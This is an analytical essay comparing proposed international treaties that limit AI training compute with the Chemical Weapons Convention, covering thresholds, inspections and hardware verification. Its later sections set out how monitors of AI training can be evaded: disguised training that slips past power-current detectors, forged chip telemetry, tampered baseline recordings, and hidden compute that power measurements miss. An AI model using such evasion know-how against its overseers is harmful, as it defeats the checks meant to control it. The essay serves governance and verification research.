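*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop any training run above a set amount of compute. The paper does not choose the amount, but it mentions 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a figure common in regulatory proposals, and suggests that a panel of experts revise the limit as training methods improve. Smaller training runs would remain legal, but anyone renting a large number of chips from a cloud provider would have to prove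 their identity and explain what the chips were for.

The paper names the OPCW as a possible model for the body that would run part of this system, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. What it mainly takes from the chemical treaty is the idea of controlling ingredients. Just as the OPCW monitors thiodiglycol, the new body would monitor the machines and materials that go into AI chips. It would keep them on a list with three tiers:

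- the main manufacturing machines and chip design software;
- components and supplies, such as specialised gases;
- equipment for packaging finished chips.

The list looks like the three Schedules, but it sorts items by their place in the factory, not by danger and commercial use.

Chip manufacturers would register their factories and report how many chips of each kind they made and who bought them. A second register would record each finished chip's successive owners. Inspectors from the international body or from national regulators would compare the reports with factory records, and certified auditors would visit large data centres. A government could request a challenge inspection, as under the chemical treaty.

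The proposal also includes a safeguard that chemistry cannot offer, a chip that counts its own calculations and stops at a limit until its owner obtains a new licence. A version using software built into existing chips might be ready within a year, but a skilled owner could tamper with it. A tamper-proof version needs several years of research. Even then, a developer might split one large training run into many small ones that each stay under the limit, much as several small thiodiglycol users can each stay under a tonne.

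Al Ramiah and colleagues overstate the strength of their model when they write that the OPCW's checks make it difficult for states to keep a chemical weapons programme hidden. Syria hid bombs from OPCW inspectors for twelve years.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed scheme is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. The draft treaty would create an agency with the same three bodies as the OPCW: a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members.

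The latest version, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), resembles the OPCW less. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published it in November 2025. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the text as an agreement between these two countries that others would join later.

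The change is realistic, since neither country would likely let a vote of fifteen governments decide a question of its own security. But it gives up the equality between members that sets the Chemical Weapons Convention apart from the nuclear treaty, because every other country would accept inspections under rules that two governments control.

The agreement would ban the development of superintelligence "by any means". Because nobody knows how much progress would be too much, it would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Training within those limits would need approval only if it used more than 10²² FLOP.

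Each government would declare every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and universities but very few individuals. An earlier draft, which Scher described in the talk, set the limit at eight.

Companies could keep running existing AI models under supervision. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted, and the technical body could permit even very large training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars.

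Scher and colleagues borrowed the chemical treaty's challenge inspections and its procedure for settling disputes. They gave governments five days instead of ten to answer each other's questions, because AI changes quickly. Most of the other mechanisms come from nuclear arms control. Round-the-clock monitoring, for example, is modeled on the IAEA's network of cameras and seals.

### A data centre with 1,600 chips

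Suppose the agreement is in force and a company in a member country owns a data centre with 1,600 H100 chips, 100 times the threshold for declaration. The chips would have cost about $50 million in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 such chips would take to reach each limit at a realistic but optimistic speed. The company's 1,600 chips would take a hundredth of that time.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,600 chips |
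|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days | Up to 1.75 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve | 7.3 days to 2 years | 1.75 hours to 7.3 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years | More than 7.3 days |

The government has 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find and register the data centre. Intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 chips by its size and electricity use, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000. For this data centre, the government may have to rely on the company's report and on sales records, much as a National Authority relies on chemical firms.

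The register lists the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The government must update it every 90 days, whereas a chemical plant's declaration covers a year. The company keeps its building and its chips, but the owner of a much smaller cluster, with perhaps 40 chips, might have to move the chips into a larger monitored site and use them over the internet.

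Continuous monitoring then begins. The technical body can station inspectors at the site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use, and repeat some of the company's declared work elsewhere to see whether the results match. It can also require slow cables between the chips. Training needs much more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables let the company keep serving its customers but prevent it from training a large model. If the technical body still can't tell what the chips are doing, the company has to switch them off.

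The permission to run existing models depends on an August 2025 judgement that those models could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so an agreement drafted today would probably also need to check what the models are used for.

Now suppose the company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take its chips about nine hours. The government must first report the plan to the technical body, with all the training code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve it in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and they may not take any data away. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and can order a pause if its abilities look worrying. If the company wanted to train for ten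 days instead, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP and need a special exemption.

Visits like the OPCW's would not be enough, because the OPCW inspects a Schedule 2 chemical site every five and a half years on average, and someone could complete a prohibited training run at this data centre in little more than a week.

If the company later sells 200 of its chips, its government must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval. The body would normally allow a sale to a buyer in another member country and refuse a sale to a buyer outside the agreement. Broken chips count as working ones until somebody destroys them under supervision.

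Finally, suppose a neighbouring country suspects that the company has another 400 chips in an undeclared warehouse. Those chips could reach the prohibited level in about a month. The neighbour asks for a challenge inspection, and if the Executive Council agrees, the host country must open the warehouse within 24 hours. Until then, officials from other members may search people and vehicles leaving it. The chemical treaty allows a government to keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they arrive.

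This inspection would be quicker than a chemical one but harder to obtain. A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it. Under this proposed treaty, both the United States and China must agree, so either could veto an inspection of a warehouse on its own territory. The draft published with the book required only a majority of the council. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to watch each other with satellites and spies, which might reveal a large hidden site but would be less likely to find a warehouse with 400 chips.

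### Alarms in place of accusations

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, partly because a request is a public accusation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposed letting data trigger some inspections instead of a government's request. The article came out of a two-day research event that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held in April.

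A study of 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 found that treaties between two countries used inspectors from an international body in 4.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for treaties among many countries. International inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom governments sent to each other's sites. These figures describe what governments agreed to and do not measure whether it worked.

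Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new AI organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. Its monitoring would follow the example of the nuclear test-ban organisation's worldwide system of 337 facilities. It would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with anything companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and go elsewhere if a government asked or the data looked odd. A sufficiently strange pattern would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They argue that governments don't request such inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia.

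The design covers only how to inspect. It does not include a ban, a compute threshold or a list of permitted activities, so it would have to be combined with rules from another source.

Automatic triggers would spare governments the embarrassment of a wrong accusation, but they would have to negotiate how sensitive to make the triggers. The OPCW already finds many innocent mismatches when it compares national trade figures. Similarly, a data centre might set off a trigger by using more electricity after the company won a large customer. An alarm also could not force a state to let the inspectors in.

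The article acknowledges three limits to the comparison with arms control:

- Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.
- Inspectors would be hard to hire. Those at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
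- AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

The sarin example overstates the contrast, because sarin is a finished weapon. A chemical reactor that can make either a drug ingredient or a nerve agent is a closer match for a cluster of chips.

Scher and colleagues partly address the problem of speed. The head of their technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. By contrast, the OPCW's members took 13 months to add Novichok to the Schedules. Scher and colleagues also specify that the members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, but not how the body could pay inspectors enough to compete with the AI industry for staff. The OPCW already struggles to fund much lower salaries.

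### What matches and what is missing

The proposal by Scher and colleagues differs most from the Chemical Weapons Convention in lacking a general-purpose criterion. The Convention's criterion lets a company hold a dangerous chemical if the purpose is peaceful and the quantity fits that purpose. Scher and colleagues instead infer the purpose from the quantity. Under their agreement, unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the company only wanted a better translation program. A limit is easier to verify than a purpose, but it prohibits a great deal of innocent work. The exemptions for medicine and self-driving cars restore some flexibility, but a company has to obtain one in advance.

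The later version also protects secrets less well. The OPCW does not give other governments the tonnages in a Schedule 2 declaration, and the agency in the book's draft treaty would similarly have kept information about training runs to itself unless it found a violation. In the later version, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, whose companies lead the industry and compete with each other.

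*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a method closer to managed access. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. British officials used the same idea in their practice inspections at nuclear weapons sites.

| Part of the chemical treaty | Closest counterpart for AI | What is missing |
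|---|---|---|
| General-purpose criterion | A ban on superintelligence by any means (Scher and colleagues) | A test of purpose; size decides instead |
| Schedules | Three tiers of chip-making equipment (Al Ramiah and colleagues); a list of approved training techniques (Scher and colleagues) | A ranking by danger and commercial use |
| Tonnage thresholds | More than 16 H100s for declaration; 10²² FLOP for approval (Scher and colleagues) | Little, but a higher limit bans the activity outright |
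| Declarations | Chip registers, updated every 90 days (Scher and colleagues); factory and sales reports (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Little; the AI versions are more detailed |
| Managed access | Viewing code and data on site (Scher and colleagues); random checks of racks (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*) | Protection from the two leading AI powers |
| Trade limits | Sales of AI chips to non-members normally refused (Scher and colleagues) | A limit on renting chips from abroad |
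| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours (Scher and colleagues); automatic triggers (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | A right that the leading powers cannot veto |

The trade limits are closest in purpose to those in the chemical treaty. Like its ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, they would give countries a commercial reason to join. They would also be much broader, because Scher and colleagues would require approval even for selling non-member countries ordinary advanced chips, including those used in smartphones.

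### A ban on development itself

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons but leaves chemists free to build larger plants and develop better catalysts and new compounds. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would halt the general advance of AI, possibly for decades. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded their training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about three times that amount. Companies could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

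Limiting compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls each year to a third of what it was. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in 27 days what now takes them two years, and the agreement would not require anyone to declare those chips. The agreement therefore restricts research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. It prohibits some of this research outright, and also bans teaching, publishing and funding it.

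To check compliance with the research ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this conceivable. But a small group with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed, and Scher called verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points. A similar chemical treaty would cap the output of every large plant, forbid research into more efficient reactions and have officials monitor chemists' careers.

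The AI agreement's penalties also go further. Members of the chemical treaty can suspend a violator's rights or refer the case to the UN Security Council. The AI agreement would, as a last resort, authorise cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities where people were trying to build superintelligence, even in countries that had never joined. Its members would promise not to retaliate.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want to stop the largest training runs, and would let governments set production quotas for AI chips. The chemical treaty limits production only for Schedule 1 chemicals, which have almost no civilian market. The civilian market for AI chips is enormous, so their makers would have much more to lose than the chemical companies did.

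Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then tell each other about large training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits on those runs.

Other recent proposals would regulate AI development without halting it. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how the most advanced AI is developed and released, in ways that independent auditors can check. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he thought it was too late to ask for a pause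 while the United States and China were speeding up, and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards.

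## Can inspectors tell dangerous AI from civilian AI?

The proposed AI treaties limit the computing that goes into a model, partly because inspectors would struggle to establish what the model is for. Chemical inspectors face the same difficulty with a tank of phosgene, yet governments agreed to admit them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a theory of when governments will accept inspections. They point out that almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use cannot explain why some technologies have arms control treaties and others don't.

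### Detection and disclosure

The first of the theory's two variables, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship has armour and large guns that no merchant ship carries, so foreign intelligence services can count battleships from a distance. A fermenter looks much the same whether it is making a vaccine or a biological weapon. Distinguishability also depends on how quickly somebody could convert the civilian version into the military one. If distinguishability is low, governments need inspectors inside facilities to detect cheating.

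Integration is how widely the armed forces or the civilian economy use a technology, and it determines how much inspectors will see beyond what they came to check. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft, because nuclear technology has only a few uses, mostly isolated from other activities. But an inspector at a drone factory may discover the weak points of many other drones, and how many the country could build in a war.

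Inspections are therefore more necessary when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but harder for governments to accept when the technology is highly integrated. Where both are true, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which governments can't agree on arms control.

They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some changed over time and count more than once, for a total of 29 episodes.

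| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a treaty | 16 episodes, including warships. Inspections are risky but seldom necessary |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Inspections are necessary and tolerable | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since 1970. Inspections are necessary but too risky |

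The results mostly fit. The only agreement to limit weapons in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. For warships and other easily recognised weapons, governments often relied on their own intelligence, as under the 1922 naval treaty. Among technologies that are hard to distinguish but little integrated, governments reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons but not on early rockets or hypersonic vehicles.

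The most persuasive evidence comes from two technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans demanded inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. As satellites took on more military and commercial jobs, however, it became harder to tell a repair craft from a weapon, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

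These comparisons involve the same two governments, which rules out some other explanations. But relations between the superpowers and the quality of their spy satellites changed over the period. Vaynman and Volpe also had to judge each technology's distinguishability and integration themselves, knowing how the negotiations had ended.

### How chemistry escaped the dead zone

The Chemical Weapons Convention exists even though chemicals are hard to tell apart and the chemical industry supplies virtually every other industry. Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, for example, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids.

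Vaynman and Volpe explain this by rating how integrated a technology is in the military separately from how integrated it is in the civilian economy. Armed forces use chemicals widely, in fuel, explosives and special resins, but they kept chemical weapons in specialist units with a narrow range of missions. Inspectors could therefore look for nerve agents without learning much about the rest of the army. Managed access protected the sensitive military sites that made or stored relevant chemicals.

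The remaining concern is the trade secrets of a very large industry. Vaynman and Volpe think these mattered less than they might have, because chemical companies were already used to inspections by their own governments and the technology was mature and widely known by the 1990s. Their argument is convincing for makers of bulk chemicals but less so for a specialty firm like Dixie Chemical, which depended on its secret methods.

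A bigger weakness of the explanation is that biotechnology since 1953 has the same ratings as chemistry, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. The ratings alone cannot explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty has none. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to whose secrets dominated each negotiation. They conclude that the military saw few risks in chemical inspections and that industry could be persuaded, whereas biotechnology companies had too many valuable discoveries to protect.

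The history does not fit this theory neatly. The Office of Technology Assessment found that military and intelligence secrets had been the greater problem in the chemical talks, and in 2001 the United States objected to the biological protocol at least as much to protect its biodefence laboratories as to protect companies. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about a new technology (who would lose secrets in an inspection, and how valuable they are) than for predicting whether a treaty will succeed.

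### Placing AI in the scheme

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. The study covers only things that can be weapons or carry them, and leaves out components, means of production and technologies that improve other weapons. It includes armoured vehicles but not engines. Vaynman and Volpe quickly rate some of the excluded technologies, and judge both semiconductors and high-performance computers to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But they warn against counting these ratings as evidence for the theory. Governments have had little reason to limit semiconductors or electricity, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence of whether one could work.

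Applying the theory to AI therefore goes beyond its data, but Vaynman and Volpe do so in their conclusion. They expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" because the signs that a system is military would be hidden in its code, and a government that opened the code to inspectors might reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what AI they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a rule of this kind, and it shows that other governments can respond to a violation only after the harm is done.

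Their forecast is about treaties on military AI, but most of the treaties described in the previous section would limit any training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would only have to distinguish large training runs from small ones and from the ordinary running of finished models, not military work from civilian work. This is a good answer to the problem of distinguishability, and it resembles how the chemical treaty's negotiators used tonnage to decide which plants to inspect. It doesn't address integration, because the same data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and an intelligence agency. It also works only if the size of a training run remains a good guide to danger.

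### One model with many uses

A company that wants to make a nerve agent in a pesticide plant has to bring in different ingredients, change the process and protect its workers, all of which can leave traces. To put an AI model to harmful use, a user may only have to type a different request. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a thief exploit them, and nothing in the data centre has to change. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the speed of conversion is close to instant.

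The best reply is that inspectors can test what a model can do without knowing what its owner intends. If a model can help design a pathogen, a treaty could restrict it even if the owner uses it only for medicine. Such a rule would be closer to the Schedules than to the general-purpose criterion, since it would rank models by danger.

Tests of AI models' abilities are not yet good enough to support a treaty. MIRI notes that in 2026 those abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to measure them. Inspectors would also need to know that the model they test is the one the company uses, since a company could cheat by substituting a weaker one. Techniques for verifying this may be available soon, but existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-funded government from defeating these checks.

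### Copies

The OPCW could verify the destruction of its members' declared stockpiles because a tonne of mustard agent no longer exists once it has been incinerated. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), the leading openly available models are around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Even if a government honestly deleted a dangerous model, it could probably never prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy. A materials balance is useless for AI models, much as it is for germs, because one hidden copy or sample is enough to make more.

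Running a copy of a model also takes far less equipment than training the original. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few chips in a single cluster. Controlling a dangerous model after training would therefore mean finding and monitoring even small groups of chips.

The usual reply, which Barnett also gives, is to act earlier, while the model is still in training. Training depends on a large installation that inspectors can find, and if a treaty stops it, there are no copies to track down. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants such a treaty, but the argument also holds for people who want only a warning. This approach requires inspectors to monitor the training run, and it does not help with models that companies have already released to the public.

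*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes another measure, which would make it harder to remove a secretly trained model from a data centre. A device on every cable that carries information in or out would record a fingerprint of the traffic, a short code that matches only the original data. An auditor could later pick some of the traffic and require the company to send the original to a secure facility. The facility would check it against the fingerprint and look for violations without showing the auditor the contents. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out of the data centre. Developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

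### A threshold that shrinks

The compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability falls every year, whereas the amount of thiodiglycol needed to make a tonne of mustard agent has not changed since the Convention took effect in 1997.

The compute needed for a given AI ability falls each year, but nobody knows exactly how fast. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess that it falls to a tenth of its previous level each year. The essay's 80% range is from a half to a fiftieth.

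Suppose that some dangerous ability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest training runs have probably passed this level already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose also that a treaty uses the limits proposed by Scher and colleagues, which ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require no approval below 10²². If the compute needed falls to 1/*g* of its level each year, then after *t* years it is

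10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ

With *g* = 10, the ability would take 10²⁵ FLOP to train after one year and 10²⁴ after two, which is the upper limit of what inspectors may approve. After four years it would take 10²² and no longer require permission. Sixteen H100 chips, a cluster just small enough not to require declaration, could then finish the training in about a week.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the run fits under the ban (10²⁴) | Time until it needs no approval (10²²) |
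|---|---|---|
| To a half (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| To a third (the estimate Scher and colleagues cite) | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| To a tenth (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2 years | 4 years |
| To a fiftieth (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

If the same were true of mustard agent, then at the middle rate, an amount that takes 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol to make today would take 100 kilograms in two years, and the plant that made it would no longer appear in the declarations.

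The range in the table is wide because the data are poor. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and many of the estimates depend on only a few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions between 2-fold and 400-fold when it compared models directly, and described the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure above Epoch AI's range.

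A treaty could plausibly slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 compared with an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times larger. If much of the measured progress comes from building bigger models, a ban on bigger models would also slow gains in efficiency.

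But the experiments behind this finding used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to larger scales. Better data probably explains another large part of the gains, and some of the best data comes from existing models. In an early case, developers trained a small language model on the output of a larger one, and it kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. If a treaty let companies keep running their present models, they could train small models on the output unless the treaty banned that too.

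A treaty body could also keep lowering the limits, as Scher and colleagues propose. Each reduction would cover more companies and more harmless work, and Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could ever train a dangerous model. Lower limits would also miss abilities that a model gains after training, when its owner lets it work on a problem for longer. So a compute threshold is probably usable for a few years, but it could not last for decades as the chemical thresholds have.

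### Better monitoring, better spying

In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, so the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode to argue that better technology alone will not make an AI treaty easier to verify.

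Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis, which sites do secret work and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. This concern comes from Vaynman's earlier *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which assesses monitoring technologies by whether the inspected country can demonstrably control the information they collect.

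AI makes this worse because it is also a tool for analysis. Software could combine a seemingly harmless list of dates and electricity readings with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a new model is due. The inspected country also has to worry about what better software will extract from the same records in five years, so it restricts what it hands over. That leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the treaty there cite the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying, so a better sensor can make agreement less likely.

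Daley's evidence for this loop is reasoning and history, not measurements. Britain's practice inspections at nuclear weapons sites show that governments can sometimes escape it. However, chemical inspectors visit for a few days and leave most of the records at the site, while an AI treaty would need sensors that run all the time.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate the one fact inspectors need from everything else, and that the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The chemical treaty includes a simple version of this, since it lets a state restrict the analysis of a sample to scheduled chemicals. Daley admits that nobody knows whether AI monitoring could achieve filterability against a determined government.

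### What is visible from outside

Inspectors can look for forbidden data centres and training runs without access to them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten detection methods, five of which need no permission from the suspected country: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, electricity use, customs records and financial records. Infrared cameras, for example, can detect the heat from thousands of chips. A government could put the chips underground, release the heat into a lake or build the data centre inside a power station, but each of these makes the project larger and involves more people who might talk.

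Barnett notes that a small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, so AI chips are concentrated in their use as well as in their manufacture. A hidden site big enough to train a leading model today would probably be easier to find than a pesticide plant that sometimes makes nerve agent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that data centres and chips are the only ingredients of AI with a notable physical footprint. This advantage applies only to large sites, however, and the paper adds that research needs relatively few chips.

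A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what the chips inside are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use now, but inspectors cannot watch thousands of chips around the clock. Researchers have therefore been looking for sensors that can monitor the chips continuously, preferably without reading the company's code or data.

### Tests on the power supply

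Inspectors could measure the electricity a chip draws to tell whether it is training a model or running a finished one. During training, the current dips regularly in a recognisable pattern, because the chip pauses after each batch of calculations to update the model. Running a finished model involves no such update.

Chips already report their power use, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine such readings, taken once a second, to detect training without access to code, model or data. But the owner's software supplies the readings, so an owner who cheats could forge them.

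In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a coil clamped around the power cable, a sensor that the inspector would own. They made 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, ran them or did work unrelated to AI. Their software used only the current to distinguish the three activities, with 97% accuracy even for models that were not in its training data.

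They then tried four ways of disguising training. Their improved detector caught three of these at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed short, light updates into ordinary use of the model, and the detector caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the dip in current raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector first records a chip's supply current while the chip does only its declared work, and the system later raises an alarm if the current departs from those recordings. The method detected all 188 bursts of training hidden within ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

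That is impressive for one chip running a small model. But if each chip in the previous section's 1,600-chip data centre had its own sensor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would face about 180 false alarms an hour, so a real system would need some way to combine the signals. The method also depends on initial recordings that nobody has tampered with. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the recordings that set the alarm's sensitivity, the system completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem.

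If a treaty limits compute, inspectors also need to know how much calculation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that electricity use is a poor measure of this, because the energy a calculation takes varies with the number format and the chip's settings, which the owner controls. Suppose the inspector knows only that a declared job takes between 8 and 10 joules per unit of work. A company that does 100 units at 8 joules each uses 800 joules, but the inspector has to accept any total up to 1,000. If secret work takes 4 joules per unit, the company can use the other 200 joules to do 50 hidden units.

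In the worst case on Nvidia A100 chips, hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's full capacity in its declared format. (It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format.) In the most restrictive arrangement considered, where the inspector could repeat the declared work under known settings, the figure fell to 5.9%. For our data centre, that is equivalent to 94 chips, which could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about four months. This is far better than having no check, but the inspector has to rerun the company's work, which again puts the company's secrets at risk.

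The sensors have the same problem. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models and even the numbers inside them, which are the secrets companies most want to keep. A sensor that proves compliance could therefore also help someone steal the model, which illustrates Daley's argument. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second, so a partial remedy might be to use a deliberately coarse sensor, or one that reports only "training" or "not training". Researchers still need to test whether this would protect the secrets.

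Even a perfect sensor of this kind would show only that a chip is training a model, not whether the model is meant to diagnose cancer or attack a power grid. Inspectors might therefore be able to enforce a limit on training, but they would have to examine a particular model to judge how dangerous it is.

All these experiments used single chips or small numbers of them, in friendly laboratories. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests gaining practice through American export controls, for example with video inspections of foreign data centres that have bought American chips. That would test the equipment, but only in foreign data centres, because the United States would not have to open its own. Daley would prefer governments, companies and scientists to test the methods jointly before any treaty talks begin. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear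 test ban, and Daley considers that far too slow for AI.

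## Do AI companies have the chemical firms' reasons to back a treaty?

AI companies own most of the data centres where inspectors would use such sensors, so a treaty would be much easier to agree if the companies supported it. The chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because they had left weapons work, had a reputation to repair, wanted to help write the rules and feared losing trade if their country stayed out.

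On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called for slower AI progress (Amodei 2026). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access, that democratic countries and their companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026). The American chemical industry took nine years to go from first supporting a ban to making that support formal policy.

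### What a limit would cost

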